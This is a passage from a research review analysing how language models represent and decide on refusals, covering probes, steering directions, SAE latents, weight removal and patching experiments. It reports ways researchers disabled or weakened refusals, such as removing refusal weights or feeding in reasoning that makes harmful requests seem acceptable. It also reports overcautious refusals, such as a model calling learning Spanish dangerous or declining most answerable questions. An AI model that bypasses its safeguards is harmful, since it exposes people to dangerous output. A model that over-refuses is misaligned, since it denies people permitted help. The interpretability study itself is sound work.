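on safety refusals. Its actual accuracy was 0.59, so the difference in difficulty explains about half of the gap. Badly placed thresholds could explain some of the rest, because Son and colleagues measured accuracy instead of AUROC. The knowledge probe may also have learned to recognise invented names, which do not occur in the safety prompts.

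### Splitting two directions into common and specific parts

Son and colleagues also split each direction, which has length 1, into a part common to both kinds of refusal and a part specific to one. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39, so they conclude that the common part dominates. But these lengths can be calculated from the cosine between the directions, so they are not additional evidence.

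To see why, let **k** and **s** be the knowledge and safety directions, both scaled to length 1, and let *c* be their cosine. The team defined the common direction **m** as the one halfway between them:

**m** = (**k** + **s**) / |**k** + **s**| = (**k** + **s**) / √(2 + 2*c*).

The common part of **k** is its component along **m**, which has length

**k** · **m** = (1 + *c*) / √(2 + 2*c*) = √((1 + *c*)/2).

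What remains of **k** is

**k** − (**k** + **s**)/2 = (**k** − **s**)/2, with length √((1 − *c*)/2).

If *c* is 0.75, the lengths are √0.875 ≈ 0.94 and √0.125 ≈ 0.35. The observed cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 give the ranges the team reports.

The common part looks large even when the directions have little in common. When the directions are perpendicular (a cosine of 0), the method gives common and specific parts of equal length, 0.71. At a cosine of 0.2, the common part has length 0.77 and the specific part 0.63.

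The method also makes the common part equally long for both kinds of refusal, since **k** and **s** are equally far from the direction halfway between them, so it cannot show that one kind depends more on the shared component than the other. The two specific parts, (**k** − **s**)/2 and (**s** − **k**)/2, are exact opposites, so moving towards the part specific to knowledge refusals is the same as moving away from the part specific to safety refusals. Because both parts lie along a single direction, the method cannot find the two separate directions that independent mechanisms would need.

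The team's probe comparison is more informative because its result does not follow from the cosine. They trained one probe to distinguish all refused prompts from all answerable ones, and another to distinguish the two kinds of refused prompt. The first probe's AUROC was about 0.45 higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels, while the second's was only about 0.11 higher.

The poor result on the second task, telling the two kinds of refusal apart, is better evidence that they look similar inside the model than the success on the first, separating refused from answerable prompts. A probe can succeed on the first task by adding together two unrelated signals. For example, if knowledge refusals sat at (1, 0), safety refusals at (0, 1) and answerable prompts at (0, 0), the sum of the two numbers would separate refused from answerable prompts perfectly. But a probe could then also tell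 the two kinds of refusal apart perfectly, which does not match the poor result on the second task.

### Does the model commit to refusing before it picks a reason?

Son and colleagues propose that refusal is a *commit-then-specify* process, in which a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and later layers specify whether the reason is ignorance or safety.

Their main evidence for the order comes from measuring, at every layer, how far each kind of refusal moved activations along the part specific to knowledge refusals at the last layer. The movement was near zero for both kinds through most of the network. In the final layers it diverged sharply, with knowledge refusals moving activations in the positive direction and safety refusals in the negative.

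The opposite signs at the last layer were inevitable. The reference direction is **k** − **s**, scaled to length 1, and before scaling

**k** · (**k** − **s**) = 1 − *c* and **s** · (**k** − **s**) = *c* − 1.

Unless the two directions are identical, one value must be positive and the other negative, so the small values at earlier layers are the only result that wasn't guaranteed. They may be small because the model can represent the same distinction differently at those layers, in which case a direction from the last layer would not capture it well.

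The team addressed this by repeating the measurement with directions from other layers, and the separation was still greatest late in the network. But they measured differences between activations without correcting for the activations' length, which often grows with depth. That growth would make the late separation look larger even if it stayed the same in proportion to that length.

The final-layer directions' effects on vocabulary also suggest that they encode wording. The common direction raised the scores of tokens such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The contrast between the two kinds of refusal separated "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". A model that writes different explanations must give high scores to different words at the final layer, even if much earlier layers determined the reason for refusing.

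The model must represent something about the reason before the late layers, because the two refused prompts differ only in whether the target is invented or sensitive. Probes also transfer imperfectly between the two kinds of refusal from the early layers on, which shows that the model represents them differently there. The late layers may therefore express a reason the model has already represented, rather than choosing one.

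Son and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect behaviour. In the three models they had trained further, they added each direction to the activations for the answerable prompts, at the layer where the two directions were most alike. Both directions increased refusals on both kinds of answerable prompt, by a large amount in Llama, a moderate amount in Qwen and a small amount in Gemma. They used random directions to control for the effect of disturbing the model.

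This test supports a shared path to refusal, at least in Llama. It is weaker evidence about the order of events, because the team detected refusals by stock phrases, so any direction that leads to "I'm sorry" would count. For the parts specific to knowledge and safety, the team presents replies to only one matched pair of prompts. Adding the knowledge part shifted the explanation toward missing information, and adding the safety part shifted it toward harm. A systematic version of this test would show whether late changes alter the reason without altering the decision, as the commit-then-specify account predicts.

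Some behaviour suggests that a model can decide to refuse without correctly identifying the reason. *RefusalBench: Generative Evaluation of Selective Refusal in Grounded Language Models* (2025) tested whether models decline questions that the supplied documents cannot answer (a protein-design benchmark has the same name). GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3 percent of these questions, but it correctly identified the type of problem just 54.1 percent of the time. It also declined more than 60 percent of the questions it could have answered, so its low failure rate reflects general caution more than skill at recognising unanswerable questions.

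### Directions that change the reason given

The directions for different types may all lead to refusal through a common stage. According to Joad and colleagues, the differences between these directions mainly affect how the model refuses. The researchers steered the models along each direction on 25 harmful prompts that the models already refused, then had another language model classify the reason in each reply. The table shows the most common classification for each direction and its share of the replies.

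| Direction added | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Incomplete request | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| No definite answer | Inability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Task beyond the model | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Seven safety types | Safety, 56–100% | Safety, 68–92% | Safety, 96–100% |

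The effect is clear in Gemma. When asked how to steal money from an old woman, it normally refuses on moral or legal grounds. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and "not capable of stealing money". With the direction for incomplete requests, it said it could not understand the question. In Llama, with three of the four non-safety directions, no single reason accounted for even half of the replies, and with two of those three, the most common reason was still safety.

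These differences could come from the subjects of the prompts instead of the reasons for refusing them. Joad and colleagues found that every type covered many subjects, but the proportions could still differ between types. They therefore rewrote prompts to keep the subject but change the reason, computed new directions, and used them to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. Without steering, 6 replies cited inability. Steering with the direction from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities increased this to 26. Directions from two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect.

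The remaining three rewrites went from non-safety types to safety. Each produced 30 to 33 replies that cited safety, compared with 26 without steering, and Joad and colleagues count these as shifts towards the new reason. With 50 prompts, such small increases could be due to chance.

Judging by the table, safety was the reason for at most about a quarter of Gemma's replies under the original directions, so rewriting the prompts removed most of those directions' influence on the reason. But the resulting mix of reasons was close to Gemma's normal one, so there is little sign that the rewritten prompts added an influence of their own. The test supports the idea that the original directions reflect more than the subject of the prompts, but it doesn't show that they mainly track the reason for refusing.

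### Changing the wording while the refusal stays

At the strengths used for that table, steering overrides the model's own decision. Khindkar and Povarova used requests that Gemma-2-9B was going to refuse anyway, to test whether a direction changes the *register* of a refusal (its vocabulary and tone) without changing the decision. They compared refusals of dangerous requests with refusals to disclose hidden instructions. The boundaries separating each kind from ordinary questions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each other.

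As described at the start of this report, adding the direction for dangerous requests made Gemma use the language of harm when refusing to disclose its instructions. Such language appeared in five of ten replies without steering, and the count rose steadily with steering strength, reaching all ten at the highest. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. The count includes phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase may be a shift to stock refusals instead of talk about danger.

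The reverse effect was much weaker. When the researchers added the direction for hidden instructions to dangerous requests, phrases like "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per hundred tokens. They suggest that the direction for dangerous requests encodes both the category of the request and the vocabulary for refusing it, while the direction for hidden instructions encodes mainly the category.

A model can appear to refuse less when it has mostly changed how it declines. Disabling SAE latents associated with hidden instructions lowered Gemma's refusal rate on requests for those instructions from 100 to 35 percent, according to a phrase-based classifier. But when a language model judged the replies, formal refusals fell only from 65 to 40 percent, while evasive answers rose from 35 to 50 percent. Gemma disclosed only slightly more, and the increase was within sampling error. Disabling these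 latents therefore mostly made Gemma evade the question instead of refusing outright.

Disabling latents can also lead to the opposite mistake, where a change in whether a model refuses is read as a change in how it refuses, so it helps to test directions on requests the model might otherwise answer. When Khindkar and Povarova set the latents for dangerous requests to the levels typical of such requests, Gemma refused 8 of 50 ordinary questions. It described learning Spanish as "complex and potentially dangerous". When they did the same with the latents for hidden instructions, Gemma refused 7 of 50, this time explaining that a language model cannot personally learn anything. Random latents caused no refusals in 150 attempts. Each set of latents therefore affected both whether Gemma refused and what reason it gave.

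### Refusing when an image does not show the answer

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested refusal directions at strengths far from saturation. They tested three models that process images and text on 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. For each model, they computed a direction from similar questions that the model had refused or answered without intervention.

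Adding the direction raised refusal rates by 1 to 15 percentage points across seven versions of the prompt. In the two versions tested with controls, a random direction and one computed from shuffled labels produced no clear increase. Each model still described images normally, refusing none of 704 such requests. Between 43 and 82 percent of the new refusals cited missing evidence, while at most 1.1 percent of questions changed from an answer to a safety refusal.

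The direction seems specific to missing evidence, but the questions were harmless, so a safety refusal would have been out of place whatever the direction did. Even when prompted to refuse unsafe requests, the models gave safety as a reason in at most 2.4 percent of their replies. The direction would need to be tested on harmful requests to show whether it is that specific.

Placing the safety instruction before the question unexpectedly raised total refusals in the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, from 14 to 27 percent, although only 1.3 percent of replies cited safety. Refusals that cited missing evidence rose from 8.6 to 16 percent. An instruction about one reason for refusing thus made the model more likely to refuse for another, as we would expect if both reasons count toward a common threshold. This is not a general pattern, because refusals rose less in the larger InternVL3-8B and did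 not rise in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Training may also affect how closely refusals for different reasons are linked. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), researchers trained a model to begin each refusal with a special token marking the category of reason. Suppressing one category's token could then change refusals of that kind separately from the others. Even if ordinary chat models handle several reasons through one common stage, developers can evidently train a model to keep them apart.

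## Do different kinds of harm feed one internal signal?

Language models refuse, on safety grounds, to help with acts as different as building a weapon, defrauding a customer, harassing a colleague and planning self-harm. A model could have a separate detector for each, recognise them all as instances of one thing, or do both, with specific detectors feeding a general signal. On the unified account, that general signal would be a concept of what to refuse, whereas on the shared-output account it might only be the start of writing a refusal.

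### Can a probe tell kinds of harm apart?

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) trained a probe to sort prompts from Aegis 2.0 into ten categories of harm, using Qwen2.5-7B's activation at the last token of the prompt. All the prompts were harmful, so the probe could not tell the categories apart by detecting harm in general. On 982 held-out prompts, its AUROC averaged 0.937 across the ten categories, while a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.497. The first probe scored 0.918 for illegal weapons, 0.889 for harassment and 0.949 for suicide and self-harm, though the last category had only 38 test prompts.

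Much of this separation probably comes from the words in the prompts. The best result came from late in the network, but the average was already 0.903 after the first layer, before the model has done much processing. When the scores are converted to sensitivity with the formula used earlier for tool use, the first layer accounts for about 85 percent of the final separation. A probe that sorts harmful prompts by subject could probably also sort harmless questions about guns, medicine and sex, so this result doesn't show that the model has ten separate detectors of harm.

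In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite picture. They trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, each for a narrow kind of harm such as racial hate or employment scams. At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the combined squared length of the 55 probe directions. If *n* directions have equal length and every pair has cosine *c*, the share that one direction can capture is

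[1 + (*n* − 1)*c*] / *n*.

With 55 probes, a share of 95 percent requires a cosine of about 0.95, so the probes were almost interchangeable.

The probes may have been so similar because of how the team trained them. Each learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ten everyday Alpaca instructions, so all 55 could have learned whatever distinguishes Alpaca from the harmful collection. The weapons and data-theft probes shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", which supports this explanation. Average accuracy also fell from 90 percent on held-out prompts to 65 percent on other datasets. When Shah and colleagues removed all 55 probe directions at five layers, Llama gave safe replies to 91 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 89 percent before, so its refusals did not seem to depend on them.

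### What remains after removing general harm

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used much better matched prompts in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless prompt asks for the same plan with heirloom tomatoes. They wrote 100 such pairs for each of 11 categories of harm and another 100 across all the categories. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one.

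From each set of pairs they computed a difference-in-means direction at the last token of the user's instruction, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues had found that activations group by harm instead of refusal. This gave a direction **v**_c for each category and a general harm direction **v**_g from the mixed set. They then removed the part of each category's direction that lay along the general one:

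**r**_c = **v**_c − (**v**_c · **u**)**u**, where **u** is **v**_g scaled to length 1.

If the general direction were (1, 0) and the direction for fraud were (3, 2), the remainder would be (0, 2). The remainder is perpendicular to the general direction at that layer by construction.

The team added these remainders to the activations for harmless Alpaca prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first asked each model whether the request could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence changed the most answers from "No" to "Certainly" in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. Those for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect.

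Second, they counted how many harmless prompts the models now refused. The table shows how similar the ranking of the 11 categories was between models, where 1 means the same order.

| Models compared | Effect on harm judgements | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The models therefore agree more about which remainders look harmful than about which ones cause refusal.

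Third, the team added a remainder at one layer and measured how closely the activations at later layers aligned with the general harm direction there. For most categories, the remainder increased alignment more than five random directions that were also perpendicular to general harm. The increase was usually largest when the team added the remainder in the middle or later layers, and it grew with the strength of the intervention. The paper shows the size of these increases only in plots.

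Like the perpendicular refusal directions discussed earlier, the remainders can influence the general direction in later layers, as we would expect if specific detectors fed a general signal. Only this third test has random controls. In the other two, the team added every category's remainder at the same strength within each model. Some categories had little effect, which is partial evidence against the possibility that any large disturbance would have the same effect.

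The remainders may still contain some information about general harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that different methods of extracting a harm direction gave nearly perpendicular directions. Removing one direction changed the other methods' AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts by at most 0.02. A remainder perpendicular to one estimate of general harm could therefore carry the same information. Park and colleagues extracted all their directions in the same way, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

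The example pairs suggest why the categories differ so much. For hate, the harmful prompt mocks an ethnic group and the harmless one celebrates it. For adult content, the harmful prompt asks for pornography and the harmless one asks for a romance. The remainders for these two categories probably represent hostility and sexual content, which can make many requests seem harmful. Malware and fraud depend more on what someone intends to do with ordinary things such as files and tax forms, so their remainders may represent little more than the topic.

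### Producing harmful content is a different ability

Researchers can also look for shared mechanisms by removing some of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and seeing which abilities disappear. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that helped a model write harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. Removing these weights, about 0.001 percent of the total or less, greatly reduced the harmful content that the models could produce, while removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

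They then tested whether removing weights found in one domain of harm reduced harmful content in another. To keep the domains separate, they left out prompts that belonged to both. For example, when they found the weights with malware prompts and tested them on privacy violations, they dropped requests for malware that steals personal data. In almost every pairing, removing the weights substantially reduced harmful content in the second domain. Weights found with malware prompts also affected hate speech, physical harm and adult content.

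The team ran this test with refusals disabled, and many of the models' replies to harmful requests became incoherent rather than turning into refusals. The result shows that different domains share weights for *producing* harmful content, but it is not evidence that they share a mechanism for *refusing* it. A model could recognise malware and hate speech with two unrelated detectors and still use the same weights to write both.

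Orgad and colleagues tested this distinction by comparing four abilities: producing harmful content, refusing harmful requests, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm with a yes-or-no answer. The table shows each ability before and after they removed the weights for producing or refusing. Production is scored from 0 to 1 and explanation from 1 to 5.

| Model and measure | Unchanged | Production weights removed | Refusal weights removed |
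|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, production | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, production | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmful requests refused | 100% | 100% | 4% |
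| Qwen2.5-14B, explanation | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 90% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless requests called harmful | 0% | 8% | 0% |

Production and refusal are clearly separable, since each survived the removal of the other's weights. Detection is less clearly separate from either. The team describes it as largely preserved after production was removed, but Llama then labelled about a third of harmless requests harmful. Removing refusal weights also made detection worse, with more false alarms in Llama and more missed harms in Qwen. These comparisons are rough, because the team took extra steps in some conditions to stop refusals from hiding the other abilities.

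The team separated harm detection from refusal in Qwen but not in Llama, where they could not remove detection without damaging the whole model. Without its detection weights, Qwen answered "no" when asked whether harmful requests were harmful, yet still refused 81 percent of them. It also answered "no" for harmless requests, so the removed weights may have been needed only to say "yes" to that question.

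The team also reports that the weights for the four abilities hardly overlap. For production and refusal, the method behind the table's refusal column rules out any overlap, because removing weights in the production set should make harmful answers less likely, while removing weights in the refusal set should make them more likely.

Removing the production weights also changed refusals in a neighbouring domain, financial advice. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions rose from 2 percent to 70 percent. The two Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but often apologised first. Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal, so production and refusal interact even though each can work without the other.

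The paper's best evidence that different kinds of harm share a refusal mechanism is the location of the refusal weights. In three models, removing only the refusal weights in five to seven adjacent layers stopped refusals about as effectively as removing all of them. The test averaged results over adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations, so refusals for several of these categories probably did not bypass those layers. The weights for producing harm were much more spread out. In both Qwen models, no contiguous half of the network was enough to reproduce the full effect.

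This narrow band suggests that refusals share a common stage well before the final layers. However, the team chose the weights in this test because they contribute to the text of refusals, so the band could hold a general judgement of harm or be where the model begins preparing to decline.

### Features that could turn a hug into a refusal

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, an undated write-up of a short research project, studied the earlier steps in Gemma-2-2B using three harmless prompts chosen to lie near the boundary of refusal. One was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model normally answers.

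Let *R* be the position of a middle-layer activation along the refusal direction, and let **h** be an activation at an earlier layer. The gradient ∇*R* is the direction in which a small change to **h** raises *R* fastest. If an SAE latent adds the direction **d** to **h**, its predicted effect on refusal is ∇*R* · **d**. A large positive value means the latent should push the model towards refusing.

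For the hugging prompt, the latents with the largest values had labels related to erotic content, sexual violence and domination. The labels of those with the most negative values included social gestures, farewells and greetings. When the researchers added the erotic latent to the prompt's activations, Gemma declined to write sexually explicit content. When they added the domination latent, it objected that hugging someone without consent is assault.

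The other prompts gave similar results with different latents. A question about testing the effect of a new bacterium involved latents for infectious disease and death. A question about getting a client to pay for a service involved latents for scams and concealment, and adding the scam latent made the model refuse to explain how to scam people. In each case, a specific cue increased a common refusal signal, as we would expect if many detectors feed into one signal.

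The three lists of top latents have none in common, which suggests that the funnel does more than add up alarms. If the refusal signal were a fixed weighted sum of earlier features, such as

*R* = **w** · **h** + *b*,

its gradient would be **w** for every prompt, and the same latents would top every list. Instead, a scam cue seems to matter more in a question about payment than in one about hugging. The model may be sensitive to whatever would make the particular request harmful, which is closer to a concept than a list of forbidden words. It could also have learned separate rules for particular combinations of cues.

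The evidence is limited to three hand-written prompts and one small model, and the researchers chose the earlier layer arbitrarily. They also strengthened latents on prompts that the model would otherwise have answered, so the results show what could make Gemma refuse, but not which features cause it to refuse harmful requests.

### One concept, or a funnel from many detectors?

A model could have a general concept of harm even if signals for specific harms feed into one signal, since it has to compute a general judgement from something more specific. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that fine-tuning created a general feature for harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, by combining features for specific harms that the model had learned in pretraining. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) is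 consistent with this order. Like the probe studies discussed earlier, it found harm signals in base models, but it found a stronger and more specific refusal signal in models trained to follow instructions.

A model with a general concept of harm should also recognise a kind of harm that none of its specific detectors covers. The closest test in these studies is in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026). The AUROC of its harm probe fell from about 1.00 to 0.78 when the hardest XSTest category was left out of training. That is still well above chance, but XSTest's categories mostly describe types of wording, so this tests unfamiliar phrasing more than unfamiliar harm. Researchers could run a better test with the matched pairs from Park and colleagues, by computing a general direction from ten categories and checking whether it separates the harmful prompts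 in the eleventh from their harmless counterparts.

If one general signal alone controlled refusal, a cue that made requests seem more harmful should also cause more refusals. This was mostly true in the experiments with category remainders. Within each model, the categories' effects on harm judgements correlated with their effects on refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94.

Qwen's results include an exception. The remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0 percent of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points, but made the model refuse 7.1 percent. With about 100 prompts, the difference in refusals is only six replies, although Park and colleagues report consistent results on a second set of prompts. If the result holds up,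 some kinds of harm cause refusals in a way that does not depend entirely on whether the model, when asked, judges the request harmful.

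## Does refusal depend on what the model recognises as harmful?

On the unified account, a model refuses a request because it has recognised that the request is harmful. But in Qwen, as just described, changing the signal for hate, harassment and violence altered many of the model's harm judgements but almost none of its refusals. Researchers can test the link by changing the harm signal and seeing whether refusals change too, or by weakening refusal and seeing whether the harm signal also weakens.

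### Steering harm and steering refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*) found that activations group by harm at the last token of the instruction and by refusal at the last token of the whole prompt. They then computed a harm direction at the instruction's last token and a refusal direction at the prompt's last token. Of the nearby tokens they checked, the instruction's last token was the only one where activations for both answered harmful requests and refused harmless requests grouped by harm in every model.

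The team acknowledges that the grouping has another possible explanation. If a model mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, its activation at the end of the prompt could fall in the harmless group even if activations there represent harm rather than refusal.

In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The choice of tokens may partly explain this, since a model can represent the same thing differently at different tokens. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show what each direction represents. The team therefore used the question described earlier, about whether a request could cause harm. Their conference slides show four cases:

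| Request | Intervention | Usual answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harm direction added | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | No | No |
| Harmful | Harm direction subtracted | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Refusal direction added | Certainly | No |

In the last case, which is the most informative, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the model's answer to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. As noted earlier, the direction may only promote refusal words such as "No", but then it still does not represent harm.

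The effect of the harm direction has been harder to reproduce. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the test on two newer models. Adding the harm direction reversed 33 percent of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. But a second test on Llama matched the size of the intervention to that of a random direction. In that test, the harm direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe".

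Strengthening the harm signal also seems to raise refusals more than weakening it lowers them. Maruyama and Pace steered OLMo-3 7B, an open model, on a mixture of harmful and ordinary questions, of which it normally refused about 31 percent. In some cases, adding a harm direction made the model refuse nearly all the questions, but subtracting it lowered refusals only modestly. They infer that harm is only one cause of refusal.

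Their direction may also capture harm poorly. They computed it from the BeaverTails and Alpaca datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes trained on this pair respond to phrasing, so subtracting the direction might leave much of the harm signal in place.

### Swapping part of one request for part of another

Reblitz-Richardson used a more precise intervention, *interchange patching*, to find out what information OLMo-3's refusals depend on. The method uses two matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. The researcher runs the model on both and copies an activation from one run into the other. If this changes the model's refusal signal, the signal depends on something that differs between the two activations.

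The researcher can also copy only part of the activation. Reblitz-Richardson copied the part in a *moral subspace*, a set of directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. One example pair contrasts a woman returning extra change to a cashier with a woman counting her change. The directions are ordered by importance, so the researcher can copy the first one, three, eight or sixteen.

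Let **a** and **b** be the activations for the two requests, and let *P*ₖ keep only the part of a vector that lies along the first *k* moral directions. If *r*(**x**) is the strength of a later signal when the activation is **x**, the *restricted-transfer coefficient* is

*R*(*k*) = [*r*(**a** + *P*ₖ(**b** − **a**)) − *r*(**a**)] / [*r*(**b**) − *r*(**a**)].

The coefficient is the change in the refusal signal from a partial swap divided by the change from a full one. Suppose **a** is (5, 3), **b** is (1, 0), and the only moral direction is (1, 0). The partial swap replaces only **a**'s component along that direction with **b**'s, which gives (1, 3). If the refusal signal is the position along (0.8, 0.6), it falls from 5.8 to 2.6 with the partial swap and to 0.8 with the full one, so the coefficient is 3.2/5, or 0.64.

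Reblitz-Richardson measured the coefficient for two signals at the token just before the reply. One separates requests that OLMo-3 refuses from those it answers, and the other separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.

| Moral directions swapped | Transfer to moral judgement | Transfer to refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
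| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Swapping random directions had almost no effect on either signal. Swapping more moral directions had a growing effect on moral judgement, while the effect on refusal levelled off near 0.24. Swapping only a harm direction, computed from matched requests, gave a refusal transfer of 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm and does not use most of what the model represents about morality.

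The sample is too small to establish the difference between the two signals. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs of requests, 23 from a first experiment and 19 from a second, and the second experiment was inconclusive by itself. In a related comparison, transfer was 0.21 higher for judgement than for refusal, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed.

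The two columns may not be fully comparable either. The judgement figures come from a separate, shared set of pairs, so they stay the same whichever request pairs are analysed. If that set resembles the moral stories used to find the subspace more closely than the requests do, the subspace would capture more of the differences within its pairs, regardless of what refusal depends on.

The experiment also does not show that refusal depends mainly on harm. The harm direction reproduces a third of the full effect and the sixteen moral directions about a quarter, so most of what changes the refusal signal lies outside each of them. The remainder could be part of the harm signal that one direction misses, or cues in the wording of the matched requests.

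A separate test suggests that moral judgement does affect refusal in OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson removed the moral-judgement direction at one layer while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 74, and the model still refused every request it had refused before. Removing five random directions changed no decisions. The judgement direction might carry moral content that feeds into the decision, or it might just lie close to something else that controls refusal.

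OLMo-3 was also an awkward choice for the main experiment because it refuses few requests of the kind tested. On a series of requests that rose in severity from budgeting to money laundering, it refused at most 17 percent at any level, though it refused 58 to 62 percent of another set of harmful requests. The patching experiment measured a signal inside the model instead of actual refusals, and on requests like those in the budgeting-to-laundering series, the signal may have little influence on what the model does.

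### Do other models work the same way?

Reblitz-Richardson ran the patching experiment on two more models. The results depend on the layer, so the table lists OLMo-3 twice, the second time at the layer used for Llama.

| Model | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgement | Refusal transfer from harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, main layer | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3-7B, same layer as Llama | 0.43 | 0.53 | – |
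| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, the moral subspace transfers refusal about as well as it transfers judgement, and much better than the harm direction. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on broader moral content. But the contrast with OLMo-3 is less sharp than it appears in the first row. At the same layer, the gap between judgement and refusal in OLMo-3 is only 0.10, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the choice of layer was partly discretionary. Refusal transfer at that layer is twice as high in Llama as in OLMo-3, which is a more noticeable difference.

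Another result supports the link between refusal and moral judgement in Llama. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, Llama's accuracy on 48 moral questions fell from 75 to 60 percent, a difference of seven questions. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy near 75 percent. Removing the refusal direction had little effect on moral judgement in OLMo-3 or Qwen.

Refusal also seems to be determined earlier in Llama than in OLMo-3. At a middle layer of Llama, copying in content from a harmful request strengthened the refusal signal, but replacing harmful content with harmless content no longer weakened it, as it had at earlier layers. Llama's refusal may therefore be largely determined by the middle of the network. In OLMo-3, replacing the harmful content still weakened the signal at a similar depth.

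The Qwen result could fit either pattern. Refusal transfer is higher than from harm alone, but its gap with judgement is 0.12, and the interval, based on 19 pairs, includes zero (−0.04 to 0.25).

No one has run the patching test on GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson instead gave it pieces of reasoning to continue. It refused all seven benign requests tested when given reasoning that they were harmful. When given reasoning that harmful requests were acceptable, it answered six of ten that it normally refused, and five of ten in a repeat. Its decision can therefore still change while it reasons.

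This does not quite show that GPT-OSS refuses because its reasoning identifies harm. In the paper's illustration, the inserted reasoning contains both a judgement that the request would assist a harmful act and a statement that the safe action is to decline. The model may have followed the statement rather than the judgement. Inserting only the judgement would show whether it is enough to produce a refusal.

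Results from other reasoning models also suggest that refusal takes shape late. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) scored how strongly each activation favours words of refusal over words of compliance:

Refusal evidence = log Σ exp(*z*ᵣ) − log Σ exp(*z*꜀),

where the *z*ᵣ are the scores of refusal tokens and the *z*꜀ are those of compliance tokens. They then measured how much each part of the network raised this value for harmful requests compared with harmless ones. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning. But the layers' MLPs, the blocks of neurons that process each token separately, added little refusal evidence until just before the answer, when their combined contribution jumped to a median of 16.8.

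Part of that jump is inevitable, because the opening words of a refusal are unlikely to come in the middle of a model's reasoning. The model could also have determined earlier whether to refuse, in a form that this vocabulary-based score misses. The result still shows that recognising harm does not immediately produce the output signal for refusal. Kompella and Mahajan found something similar in a multilingual model.

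### Fine-tuning that weakens refusal but not recognition

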